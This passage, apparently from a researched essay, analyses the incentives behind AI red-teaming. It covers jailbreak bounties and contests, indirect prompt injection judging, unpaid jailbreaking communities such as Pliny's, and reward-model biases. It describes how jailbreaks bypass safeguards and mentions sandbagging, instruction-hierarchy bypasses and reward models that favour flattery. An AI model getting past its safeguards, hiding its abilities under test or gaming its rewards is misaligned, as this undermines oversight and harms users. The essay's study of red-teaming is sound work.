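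The paper gives no rate for these errors, so readers can't subtract them from the 62,000 successes. The researchers used a stricter judge, with instructions to reject such entries, for the set of attacks they kept for later testing. They also recommend using stronger models as judges and testing the criteria more before a contest starts.

Appeals correct only the judge's wrongful rejections, because participants have good reason to keep quiet when their own invalid entries pass. To catch undeserved passes, the organisers have to check a sample themselves or pay somebody to look for them.

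In 32 scenarios, the indirect prompt injection contest used both a program and a language model as judges. The program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and the language model scored the agent's visible reply from 0 to 10 against one to three criteria, including whether the reply concealed what had happened. Seven other scenarios used only the program, and two used only the language model. The language model didn't receive the participant's hidden text, which made it harder to influence directly, but participants could still influence it through the agent's reply.

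The criteria had a large effect on the results. About 16% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the check on harmful actions, but only about 53% of those also passed the language-model judge, so the success rate was 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, that judge passed only about 24%. The researchers chose the pass mark of 7 from experience in earlier contests and did not tune it on this contest's data. A different mark would have changed which attempts succeeded and might have changed the gap between the models.

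### The 2026 relaunch

On October 20, 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with another indirect prompt injection contest and a $300,000 prize pool, its largest so far. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the contest, which added new scenarios each week through November 2. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, thinks fewer people are now both able and willing to test frontier models.

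Fredrikson's explanation is that the work has become more technical. In 2024 participants mostly tried to get chatbots to say forbidden things, and skilled people could usually beat even the better-protected models within about a day. Models are now more robust, and an attack on an agent may require a realistic web page or document. In the decision rule, the cost c has risen and the chance of success p has fallen, so it may take a larger prize to keep the same people searching.

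The Arena's community, measured by participation in its Discord channel, grew to about 15,000 and has not fallen. Fredrikson said it would have shrunk without a lot of work to keep people engaged. Discord numbers are a poor measure of active searchers, since the 464 people in the earlier prompt injection contest would be only about 3% of that community.

A smaller pool could also be less varied. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, and higher technical demands will probably discourage people with non-technical backgrounds first. Gray Swan has added beginners' challenges, training certificates and a route to paid testing work, which make it easier to learn and make a good record more valuable. Fredrikson still thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become competent without years of experience.

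Automated testing may make up for some of the lost human effort. Gray Swan trained Shade, its automated red-teaming tool, partly on techniques from the Arena. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Shade was used to test a new model in 85 realistic coding and personal-assistant tasks. Shade can apply Arena participants' discoveries to models they never tested. But if its training examples are as concentrated as the Arena's activity, a few dozen people's favourite methods will strongly influence which weaknesses it finds.

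## Unpaid jailbreaking communities

Many people look for jailbreaks without a contract or a prize. They try out new models and compare results on Discord, a chat service divided into communities called servers, and on the public sites Reddit and X (formerly Twitter). For them R, the money in the searcher's decision rule, is zero, so they must value the reputation, enjoy the search or want to use the jailbreak themselves. Their choice of targets is therefore evidence of where searchers look when there is no prize to influence their choice.

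### Growth after ChatGPT's release

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people began posting screenshots of jailbreaks on Twitter and Reddit. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) links the sudden growth in jailbreaking to chat interfaces, which let anyone attack a model in ordinary language. Earlier attacks on AI systems had mostly required technical skill. The core group was small at first. One person interviewed for the paper that winter thought that at most a dozen people on Twitter were really active.

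Larger groups soon followed. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak gained 12,800 members in six months. Shen and colleagues found only 183 accounts that had shared a jailbreak there, about 1.4% of the 13,500 members they reported. Other members may have tested the prompts or commented on them.

### Why people take part

Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023. They first approached the people who were most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The group included professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Some worked on companies' red teams.

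The researchers used grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from interviews instead of testing a hypothesis chosen beforehand. They labelled more than 2,000 passages in about 27 hours of recordings and grouped the labels into themes. They used "most" to mean more than 14 of the 28 interviewees and "many" to mean 7 to 13, instead of giving exact counts.

Most interviewees took part in their own time, mainly because they were interested. Most found it fun, and some kept at it for hours because they were curious about what the models could do. Many also worried about the technology. One wanted the public to see that safeguards fail against a clever opponent, even if OpenAI's chief executive might believe otherwise.

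Recognition mattered too. When the interviewers asked about outside rewards, many people mentioned the credit they got for adding to the discussion or for a popular post. One person's post reached about 100,000 people. Others hoped the work would lead to a job.

Most interviewees who did this for recreation spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, but occasionally up to a day if they planned to write an article or blog post about it. The prospect of an audience seems to have made a longer search worthwhile, as the decision rule predicts.

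The sample can't show how common each motive is among jailbreakers in general. Inie and colleagues looked for people who published their results, so they probably missed many who didn't. People may also find it easier to admit to curiosity than to a wish for attention. The interviews date from the first weeks of ChatGPT, when a successful attack took far less work than it does against today's best-protected models.

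### What people shared in 2023

Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts that people had posted on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023, or that others had already collected in datasets. Users had marked 1,405 of these as jailbreaks.

The jailbreaks came from at least 803 accounts. Of these, 632 shared only one jailbreak each, which together made up as much as 45% of the collection. Another 28 accounts shared jailbreaks over more than 100 days, posting about nine each, or roughly 18% of the total. Activity was spread much more widely than in Gray Swan's prompt injection contest, where 50 people had most of the successes. But posting a prompt is easier than passing a contest's judge, and Shen and colleagues found that comments under a shared jailbreak were often about whether it worked.

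The prompts were less varied than their number suggests. The researchers sorted the jailbreaks into 131 groups with similar wording. About nine in ten groups had fewer than nine prompts, and these small groups typically came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The larger groups came from 24 accounts and lasted 208 days on average. Shen and colleagues think people copied and adapted the prompts that worked and dropped the rest. That is a sensible way to get a working jailbreak, but it concentrates effort on weaknesses the community already knows.

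The collection is poor evidence of which topics people asked about, because many of these jailbreaks were general-purpose prompts to which users added their own questions. Shen and colleagues tested the prompts on 13 topics, but they took the topics from OpenAI's usage policy and had GPT-4 write the questions. Across six models, the jailbreaks succeeded most often on political lobbying (85.5%), legal opinions (79.4%) and pornography (76.1%). These figures measure how weak the safeguards were in each area, not what users wanted.

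Some prompts do reveal their purpose. One of the larger groups of prompts required profanity in every sentence. Another seems to have been used for sexual role-play, because ChatGPT refused to write campaign emails when given one of its prompts, saying its sole purpose was "satisfying men's desires". It wrote the emails without the jailbreak. Inie and colleagues' interviewees mentioned games in which they tried to get a model to explain how to cook methamphetamine, evade taxes or raise the dead, and a weapons bounty would not cover any of these uses.

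Shen and colleagues also tested three separate safety filters, which were earlier tools of the same kind as the classifiers in Anthropic's bounties. The best one lowered the jailbreaks' success rate by 9.1 percentage points, and the other two lowered it by 3.0 and 1.9. Unpaid searchers in 2023 therefore had little need to study safety classifiers, because a jailbreak that worked on the model usually got past the filter too.

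A later study, *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), describes how the website JailbreakChat gave successful jailbreaks public recognition. The site ran from early 2023 to 2024 and let people submit jailbreaks and vote on whether they worked, then ranked them by net votes. This kind of ranking favours jailbreaks that many people want and can check themselves. A prompt that exposes a rare error in advice about drug interactions, for example, would get few votes, because few visitors would try it and fewer would recognise the error.

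### Pliny the Liberator and BASI

The best-known unpaid jailbreaker goes by Pliny the Liberator, formerly Pliny the Prompter. OpenAI presented GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on May 13, 2024. At 2:29 p.m., Pliny posted a working jailbreak on X, according to VentureBeat, a technology news site. It made the model write explicit lyrics and try to diagnose patients from X-ray images. Pliny had already published jailbreaks for models from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

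In 2023 Pliny also founded a Discord server called BASI, at first for a handful of friends from Twitter who set each other red-teaming games. By December 2025 it had 40,000 members, according to the page for Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, a podcast interview with Pliny and a collaborator known as John V. Gray Swan's Discord community is well under half that size. Pliny and John V also belong to BT6, a group of 28 hackers who admit new members for their skill and integrity.

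Pliny told VentureBeat that the reasons for jailbreaking included an intense dislike of being told that something is impossible and the satisfaction of beating a company with far more resources. Pliny also objects to safeguards on ideological grounds, and hopes that jailbreaks will persuade people that content filters are largely futile and that AI would be better without them. At the time of the interview, Pliny also did paid contract work that included some red teaming, and a public record of jailbreaks presumably helps to attract such work.

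According to Latent Space, Pliny turned down the $30,000 bounty in Anthropic's 2025 public contest and complained about faults in the interface, failures by the judge and changes to the goal. Anthropic's own figures partly support the complaint about the judge, although the judge's failures affected few entries.

Pliny also wanted Anthropic to release the contest data. BT6 refuses work if it cannot publish the data, and Pliny and John V say they have turned down corporate contracts. OpenAI's biology bounty would not meet BT6's condition because it requires a non-disclosure agreement. A developer that insists on secrecy therefore loses some skilled searchers at any price it is likely to offer.

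There is also no agreed judge of whether a publicly claimed jailbreak is real. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and Pliny soon claimed to have bypassed its safeguards and obtained harmful material on hacking and chemistry. Anthropic replied that the posted examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. The blog Schneier on Security nevertheless treated the bypass as fact in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026).

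Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* notes that AI has no formal disclosure process comparable to CVE, the shared catalogue of known software flaws. Searchers and developers both have an interest in how a dispute ends, and without such a process, a searcher can gain a reputation from an unchecked claim and a developer can deny a real weakness.

### Fame, access and curiosity

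If unpaid searchers want recognition, they should prefer famous models, try to be first and look for results that are easy to show. The evidence that they prefer famous models is mixed. On FlowGPT, a website where uploaders had to name each prompt's target model, about 90% of jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5 and fewer than 3% for GPT-4. GPT-4 was more advanced and probably more impressive to break, but GPT-3.5 was free to use in ChatGPT. Most people seem to have attacked the model they had access to, much as outsiders in the browser studies concentrated on stable releases.

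The most committed people, by contrast, turned to new models quickly. The most prolific account in Shen and colleagues' data, which shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days, soon moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Pliny likewise attacks new models soon after their release. The timing alone is not enough to determine their motives. They may be racing for recognition, since only one person can be first. They may also be curious, because a new model is more interesting than an old one and its developer has had no time to repair what outsiders find.

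The preference for results that are easy to show has better support. Anyone can understand a screenshot of a chatbot swearing or explaining a drug recipe, and can check it by copying the prompt. Some of Inie and colleagues' interviewees doubted that the offensive language that attracted most press attention was the most harmful output. They worried more about misinformation and automated hacking, which are harder to show in one screenshot. In the decision rule, S depends on whether an audience can recognise a find, so reputation alone gives little reason to look for an error that only a specialist would notice.

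Curiosity and play have also led people to kinds of weakness that the bounties on weapons-related jailbreaks would not have paid for. One interviewee described ordinary personal problems to a counselling model, and it suggested suicide. Another told an acquaintance how a website that wrote illustrated children's stories could go wrong, and the acquaintance then got it to produce gruesome pictures. A third planned a grid of tests that paired social groups with kinds of attack, to learn whether a model failed more often on gender or on race.

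Jailbreakers motivated by ideology also draw attention to harmless requests that safeguards wrongly block. Anthropic's bounties paid nothing for finding these. Pliny argues that jailbreaks unlock useful things such as humour, songs and medical or financial analysis. A developer might have good reasons to restrict some of these, but a popular jailbreak for a harmless purpose is a sign that the safeguards block something many people want.

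However, people who search for fun keep poor records. Most interviewees had no organised way to track their prompts or results, although many thought they should. The community's knowledge was scattered across screenshots, group chats and blogs. The communities may therefore explore more than their published jailbreaks suggest, and developers cannot repair weaknesses that people find but never record.

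### Publishing a jailbreak or reporting it privately

People who want to use a jailbreak have a reason to hide it. Shen and colleagues found Discord users who asked others not to post prompts on public sites, where the developer might notice them. One group of jailbreaks took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit.

A simple model explains the choice. Let v be what the jailbreak is worth to its finder per day, T_q the number of days it will work if the finder keeps quiet, and T_p the number of days it will work after publication. As before, S is the value of the reputation. For someone who cares only about these gains, publication is worthwhile when

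S > v(T_q − T_p)

Suppose that a jailbreak is worth $2 a day and would last 240 days in secret but only 40 days in public. Publishing it costs the finder 200 days of use, or $400, so the finder should publish only if the reputation gained is worth more than that. Pliny told VentureBeat that, as far as Pliny knew, no developer had ever fully patched one of these jailbreaks. If that is right, a jailbreak lasts nearly as long in public as in secret, and publishing it costs the finder almost nothing.

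The formula leaves out the effects on everyone else. Publishing a jailbreak lets others learn from it, and even professional red-teamers told Inie and colleagues that they had used Twitter to build up their own tools. It also lets people with worse intentions use the jailbreak until the developer responds, which can take a long time. Shen and colleagues identified five jailbreaks that succeeded at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days.

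Developers respond to published jailbreaks, but their repairs can stop many known prompts without removing the weakness behind them. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested worked less than a tenth of the time. The most effective ones still succeeded 47.7% of the time, and slightly altered copies succeeded 85.7% of the time.

Private reports have the same limitation. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Forlini and Kahn (2026), in *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks' unlock dangerous cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6*, report that the institute often needed only hours to develop one, although OpenAI had given it privileged access that probably helped. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific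 jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company Aisle, told the reporters that such patches block individual attacks but leave the broader category open.

Because the report was private, criminals had nothing to copy, but outsiders also could not check the repair, since OpenAI did not explain what it had changed. When a jailbreak is published, anybody can test whether the repair works.

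The strongest pressure on Anthropic in 2026 seems to have come from a private warning, although publication is supposed to put more pressure on a developer. Days after Fable 5's release, researchers at Amazon found a way past its safeguards against hacking. Their warning reached the White House, and on June 12 the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its underlying model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationalities, so it disabled both models for everyone. A source told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to pull its newest model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow.

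According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, Anthropic then added a classifier that blocks Amazon's reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic had also tried the technique on other models, including its own older ones and two from OpenAI, and got the same behaviour. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that Fable 5 returned on July 1, after the government lifted the restrictions. A private report to Anthropic alone might have led to the same classifier without the shutdown.

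0DIN, a company that sells tools for testing AI models, instead attributes the shutdown to Pliny's viral post. The reporting on Amazon's warning is more detailed, and Anthropic's explanation also centred on that warning. While the post was attracting attention, 0DIN tested Fable 5 and found that 11 jailbreaks from its private catalogue worked before the shutdown cut the testing short. The same exercise had found 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 on Opus 4.8. 0DIN has a commercial interest in showing that its catalogue matters, but the results suggest that Anthropic's safeguards had improved a great deal, although the public argument over a single jailbreak gave the opposite impression.

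## Programmes designed to find many kinds of failure

Prizes and reputation both draw searchers towards weaknesses that pay well or are easy to show. Developers that want to find other weaknesses can change what they pay for. Anthropic's bounties pay most for universal jailbreaks, and Gray Swan rewarded speed on its leaderboards. Four programmes between 2022 and 2025 used different rules: Redwood Research and Google DeepMind hired testers, a bounty at the DEF CON hacker conference paid for evidence of a pattern of failure, and OpenAI scored entries partly on novelty.

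### Hired testers with a free choice of attack

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, wanted a classifier that almost never missed a harm. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used injuries in fiction as a mild stand-in for catastrophes. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and the classifier had to reject the new sentence if it described a character being injured. Contractors then looked for injuries that the classifier missed.

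Redwood found the contractors mainly through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Surge AI. They could write anything that the classifier gave a low score but in which a human reader would still recognise an injury. In the first round they worked unaided. In the second, a language model paraphrased what they had written, and in the third they had an editing tool that suggested changes. The three rounds produced 18,910 training texts, which replaced the same number of ordinary story excerpts, about 11% of the training set. In the final tests the contractors clocked in and out, so the researchers knew how long each failure took to find.

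| | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a missed injury, with the tool | 13 minutes (95% interval 12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |
| Time to find a missed injury, without it | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |
| Injuries missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless texts blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Retraining the classifier roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, the cost of finding one with the tool rose from $6.50 to $13. Redwood's hired testers kept attacking the retrained classifier, but if Redwood had paid $10 per failure and no wages, anyone who could earn $30 an hour elsewhere would have attacked only the first classifier.

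Redwood set a very strict threshold, which is partly why the classifiers missed few harmful passages in ordinary text, and why they blocked about a quarter of harmless texts. A chat service could hardly accept that rate, but a story generator can write another sentence when one is blocked, and readers thought the filtered stories were about as good as the unfiltered ones.

The contractors missed some of the worst failures. They tended to submit borderline or ambiguous injuries, especially against the later classifiers. When Redwood's own researchers attacked with the same tool but different ideas, they got much more explicit injuries past the classifier. In the interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022), Ziegler, the project's lead author, called the results "a little bit disappointing". Training had helped against the kinds of attack the contractors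 used, but he thought others probably still worked.

Redwood's researchers later partly blamed their own instructions. They had told contractors to get the classifier's score as low as possible, and the easiest way to do that was to write something that only just counted as an injury. They had also updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, so contractors could keep reusing a tactic that worked. Surge AI says that once its team had found a promising approach, it too concentrated on related ones. Redwood's researchers suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the contractors' habits instead of injuries in general.

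Hiring testers therefore doesn't guarantee that they will find many kinds of failure. The contractors weren't competing for a prize, but trying to lower a score shaped their search much as a prize would have.

The classifier was tiny by today's standards, and a larger one would probably have classified more of the stories correctly. Developers have also automated much of the rewriting, but the PIPETTE experiment on prompt injection suggests that variety still matters when the work is automated.

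### Assigned combinations

Google DeepMind gave its testers less choice. For *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a language model in January 2024. A program wrote each tester's instructions by randomly selecting which rule of a content policy to make the model break, how aggressively to try and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a group by race, gender or both. Testers chose the topic themselves but had to do so before they began.

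Google DeepMind paid testers for their time, at rates that met local living-wage standards, so their pay gave them no reason to rush. Testers earned the same amount per hour whether they were given a difficult rule or an easy one.

To see how the assignments affected coverage, Weidinger and colleagues compared STAR with two earlier collections whose testers had more open instructions, one from Anthropic and one from a public event at DEF CON. They also included conversations that real users had flagged for bad model behaviour. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each source and sorted them by meaning into 20 themes.

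The table combines some of these themes. The bottom row uses the effective-number formula from the Gray Swan contest, but with each theme's share of conversations instead of each person's share of successes. A collection spread evenly over all the themes would score 20.

| Theme | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racism, and bias by race or gender | 41.7% | 5.7% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
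| Medicine and wellness | 14.2% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| Crime and other malicious acts | 4.1% | 36.1% | 8.0% | 2.1% |
| Passwords, financial and personal data | 0.4% | 3.5% | 25.0% | 3.4% |
| Advice, software and images | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 43.6% |
| Effective number of themes | 7.4 | 8.3 | 10.3 | 7.3 |

The two earlier collections were a little broader than STAR by this measure, so the counts don't fully support Weidinger and colleagues' conclusion that open instructions don't produce broader coverage than specific ones. But the earlier collections also concentrated on a few themes that their organisers had not singled out, such as malicious use and personal data, while STAR's testers concentrated on the areas Google DeepMind had assigned them. The assignments gave the developer control over the search with little loss of breadth.

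This was not a controlled experiment, because the three groups of testers worked for different organisations and attacked different models. Sorting the conversations another way would also give different numbers. Randomly assigning the same people to open or specific instructions would give better evidence.

Random assignment revealed a weakness that a jailbreak hunter would be unlikely to report. The model was more likely to produce stereotypes about some groups of women of colour than its separate results for race and gender would predict. Showing this takes many comparable conversations about many groups, including those that the model treats well, and jailbreak hunters win no prizes for conversations in which nothing goes wrong.

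STAR also shows how the choice of judge affects what counts as a find. Two people rated each conversation, and a third decided if they disagreed strongly. When the target was a particular group, the raters normally came from that group, but Google DeepMind also collected ratings from outsiders. Group members judged that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, and outsiders in 41%. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper gives the outsiders' figure for the two rules combined as 30% in one place and 39% in another, so the separate results are safer to use. Outsiders judging a contest would have rejected some of the hate speech that group members recognised.

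The programme's testers worked only in English, and Google DeepMind could not recruit as many people as it wanted from some groups, including non-binary people and Asian and Hispanic men. Weidinger and colleagues limited each conversation to five instructions because people, unlike computer programs, can follow only so many at once.

### Paying for a pattern of failure

A single bad answer is weak evidence of how a language model or a classifier usually behaves. Suppose a safety filter's documentation lists a 5% miss rate for harmful requests. Someone who sends it 20 harmful requests has a 64% chance of seeing at least one miss even if that rate is correct. Six misses would be much stronger evidence that the true rate is higher, because a filter with a 5% miss rate would miss six or more in only about one of every 3,000 such tests.

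Generative Red Team 2, a two-day bounty at DEF CON in August 2024, offered its larger payments for this second kind of evidence. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, the classifier that screened its inputs and outputs. The organisers published documentation with deliberately unachievable claims, and participants had to show that the system did not meet them to win money. They sent 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

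The organisers' software recorded every prompt and answer, so reviewers could check for selective reporting. Six misses in 20 requests prove nothing if somebody picked the 20 from several hundred. The reviewers found several reports whose arguments didn't match their own data.

During the event, participants used to ordinary security work kept sending single jailbreaks, so the reviewers introduced $50 payments for interesting single prompts and kept the $500 payments for systematic failures. Participants then found they could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each. At the end of the first day, the reviewers stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks.

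One participant, whom McGregor and colleagues call the security engineer, objected to the change but later earned $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid. That included two $500 payments and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe the engineer would have given up without the early $50 payments. Small rewards can keep a searcher interested long enough to learn a harder task, but they need a limit.

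The rules allowed reports of many kinds of failure, but the reports varied only a little. The documentation presented OLMo as suitable for all common uses of a language model, so participants could have reported bad translations or arithmetic errors. In the vast majority of reports, they instead challenged the claims about filtering, and in most they tried to get harmful text out of the system. Many people go to DEF CON to do that, and a different definition of success wasn't enough to change their focus in two days.

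OLMo's documentation implied that the model could give legal advice. A participant with a background in policy research showed that it did so readily and sometimes made things up. The reviewers changed the documentation to rule out legal advice, which warns careful users but does not stop the model from giving it. A jailbreak bounty would have paid nothing for this finding, although lawyers had already got into trouble for submitting court papers that cited cases invented by chatbots.

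Even the winner of the prize for the best single submission recalls in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* being confused at first about how a flaw differed from a vulnerability. After talking to an organiser, the winner realised that the task was to attack the model's documentation, not the model.

Reviewing was hard even with only 200 reports. McGregor and colleagues compare each review to a small peer review of a scientific paper. The reviewers returned most reports after a quick first check, usually because the participant had shown one example of a known problem rather than a pattern. They also in effect ran a help desk, because many participants didn't know what a good report looked like.

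Deciding what counted as harmful took judgement too. The same answer might be fine for one user and dangerous for another, or legal in one country and taboo elsewhere. The reviewers could consult legal experts, and they looked up chemicals themselves. McGregor and colleagues think they could assess everything partly because the hackers had similar backgrounds. A more varied crowd would have sent more varied reports, which would have required more kinds of expert and more time per report.

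The reports also exposed a fault in how the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo. When WildGuard detected something harmful, the system prompted OLMo again with instructions to refuse, rather than blocking the answer. This made jailbreaks easier than the reviewers had expected. As with the deployment mistake in Anthropic's 2024 test, some attacks succeeded because of how the classifier was deployed, not because it misclassified content.

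The event was partly a trial of a proposal for coordinated flaw disclosure, a process for reporting AI failures that go beyond security holes. Researchers are still working on such reporting, and a 2026 paper on it, *FLARE-AI*, cites the same proposal.

### Scoring novelty

OpenAI scored entries partly on novelty in a contest on gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights anyone can download. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the contest opened on August 5, 2025, the day the model came out, and that the model runs on most computers with 16 GB of memory. Participants could therefore test it on their own computers and examine its inner workings, and they can do neither with the classifiers in the biology bounties.

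Sculley, Marks and Howard (2025), in *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, set out the rules on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. The prize fund was $500,000, split into ten equal prizes of $50,000. Each team had three weeks to submit up to five findings, and the judges gave each finding 0 to 10 points on five scales:

- severity of harm
- breadth of harm
- novelty
- reproducibility
- methodological insight

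They also scored the clarity of the whole report and, if the team supplied any, the quality of its code.

The rules gave no weights for the five scales. If the judges simply added the points, novelty and breadth each counted for a fifth of a finding's score. But breadth meant the number of people who could be harmed, from nobody at 0 to billions at 10, and a team got no points for making its five findings of different kinds.

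Simply adding the scores could easily rank a severe but familiar problem above a mild but new one. For example, a familiar problem that scored 8 for severity, 8 for breadth and 1 for novelty would beat a new one that scored 1, 2 and 8 by six points if they tied on the other two scales. The novelty scale did discourage exact repeats, since duplicates of known flaws scored zero.

According to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), more than 5,900 people entered the challenge and over 600 competitors were ranked at the end. The prize fund was about $85 per entrant, almost the same as for Gray Swan's two 2025 contests. DEF CON's prize fund was only about $20 per entrant, but that event lasted two days.

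Several of the successful projects concerned failures outside the usual weapons questions. Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software, won one of the ten prizes with work on failures of agents built on the model. The participant ndurner received an honourable mention for work on sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do when it appears to be under test. *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes ndurner's work.

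Other projects were closer to ordinary jailbreaking. ndurner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* reports that Charles Ye and a partner got past the model's instruction hierarchy, the ranking that determines whose instructions it should follow. A top-20 team led by Shuo Chen studied weaknesses in safeguards that rely on the model's own reasoning. The organisers' suggested topics included deception, sabotage and reward hacking but not plain jailbreaks, so participants seem to have pursued some of their usual interests, as they had at DEF CON.

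The winning entries are also a selective record of what participants looked for. A dull finding with a low severity score had little chance of a prize, however new it was. The full set of entries would be better evidence of coverage than the winners alone.

Review was again a bottleneck. The rules named seven judges and allowed 16 days for judging. With 600 entries and no screening, each judge would have had to read about 86 reports, or more than five a day, even if only one judge read each report. Each report could contain five findings.

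*What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) places the contest among efforts to evaluate models alongside rapid releases. The contest could do little for people who were already using the model, because OpenAI cannot repair downloaded copies. Its findings were mainly useful for later models and for outside researchers.

*Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues) describes an Amazon tournament in which five university teams built automated red-teaming bots to attack safe AI assistants for software development, built by five other teams. This format could address one of Redwood's problems if defenders repair their systems between rounds, because an attacker who relies on one tactic will then stop winning.

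### Paying for effort or for finds

Hiring testers changes the searcher's decision rule. If W is the wage for an attempt, a person will search when

W + p(R + S) > c

Without a prize or an audience, R and S are zero and the rule becomes W > c. The chance of success, p, no longer affects the decision, so a developer can have people search where they will probably find nothing.

This doesn't make dull weaknesses cheaper to find. In the earlier example of a $600 search with a 5% chance of success, only a payoff of more than $12,000 would attract anyone. A developer that hires people for the same search pays $600 per attempt and needs 20 attempts on average, which also comes to $12,000, but the developer now bears the risk of finding nothing.

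The developer also learns from failed attempts. If testers hold 40 conversations about one group and the model never breaks the rule, its true failure rate for that group is probably below about 7.5%, by the same rule that FAR.AI used for its leaderboard. Most bounty hunters don't report searches that found nothing. A sponsor can recover some of that information by logging every attempt, as the DEF CON organisers did, but the logs will contain few attempts wherever searchers expected no reward.

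Uneven coverage of a content policy can make some failures much easier to miss. For example, if testers divide a policy into 200 combinations of rule, use and group, and spread 8,360 conversations evenly over them, each combination gets about 42. If the model fails in 5% of conversations about one combination, the testers have an 88% chance of seeing it fail at least once. If they instead devote 80% of their conversations to the 20 combinations they find most interesting, each of the other 180 gets about nine, and the chance of seeing the same failure there drops to about 38%.

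Neither calculation covers combinations outside the 200 listed, where assigned testers will find weaknesses only by accident. STAR's comparison suggests how large such gaps can be. Two themes (advice, and software and images) made up 44% of the conversations flagged by users but only 1.3% of STAR's. Some of the gap has other causes. For example, testers could not upload documents, and users may flag an answer that is merely useless.

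However, the undirected testers did no better on those two themes. Their instructions allowed them to explore both, but they tested other things. Letting testers search widely helps little if they all have similar interests, which is why the policy researcher at DEF CON found something that hundreds of hackers had overlooked.

A developer could combine the two methods by hiring testers to work through a list of combinations and offering prizes only for failures outside the list. Each accepted report would add an entry to the list. Complaints from ordinary users could also add entries, because these users reach parts of a system that testers neglect. The prizes would have to cover mild failures as well as severe ones, or searchers would go back to looking for jailbreaks.

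Automation should make testing the assigned combinations much cheaper. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that programs could explore these while people handle difficult cases and choose new areas to test. The AI attacks on vulnerable software described earlier cost $0.30 to $0.60 per attempt. At that rate, 8,360 attempts would cost about $2,500 to $5,000. Conversations about stereotypes might cost more or less, and people would still have to judge many of them because the verdict can depend on the reader.

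## Reward models, which outsiders rarely get to test

Anyone with an account can send messages to a chatbot and see which ones its safety classifier blocks. Reward models are harder to reach because developers use them during training and seldom let the public query them. The same is true of other training graders, such as programs that score a model's code by running tests on it. Few outsiders look for weaknesses in these evaluators, but every model trained on their scores can exploit those weaknesses.

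### Little access and little reward

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), Christian, Kirk and colleagues wrote that no major company or nonprofit lab had openly released a reward model. Access has improved a little, and the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested included one from the Allen Institute for AI. But a flaw in an open reward model may not exist in the private ones behind the leading chatbots, because Christian and colleagues found stark differences even between models from the same developer.

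People who use a finished chatbot see its answers but not the scores that shaped them. If the chatbot rambles, an outsider can rarely tell whether the cause is the reward model, the example answers it learned from or its current instructions.

Proving the cause would bring little reward anyway. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and AI judges preferred the wordier answer 60.1% of the time and the more structured one 89.5% of the time. Across all the biases studied, they disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of comparisons. Fein and colleagues also found a bias towards flattery, and a simple correction that worked for length did not fix it. These faults can affect millions of answers, but a screenshot of one answer that is two sentences too long won't attract much attention.

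### Paid programmes and outside assessors

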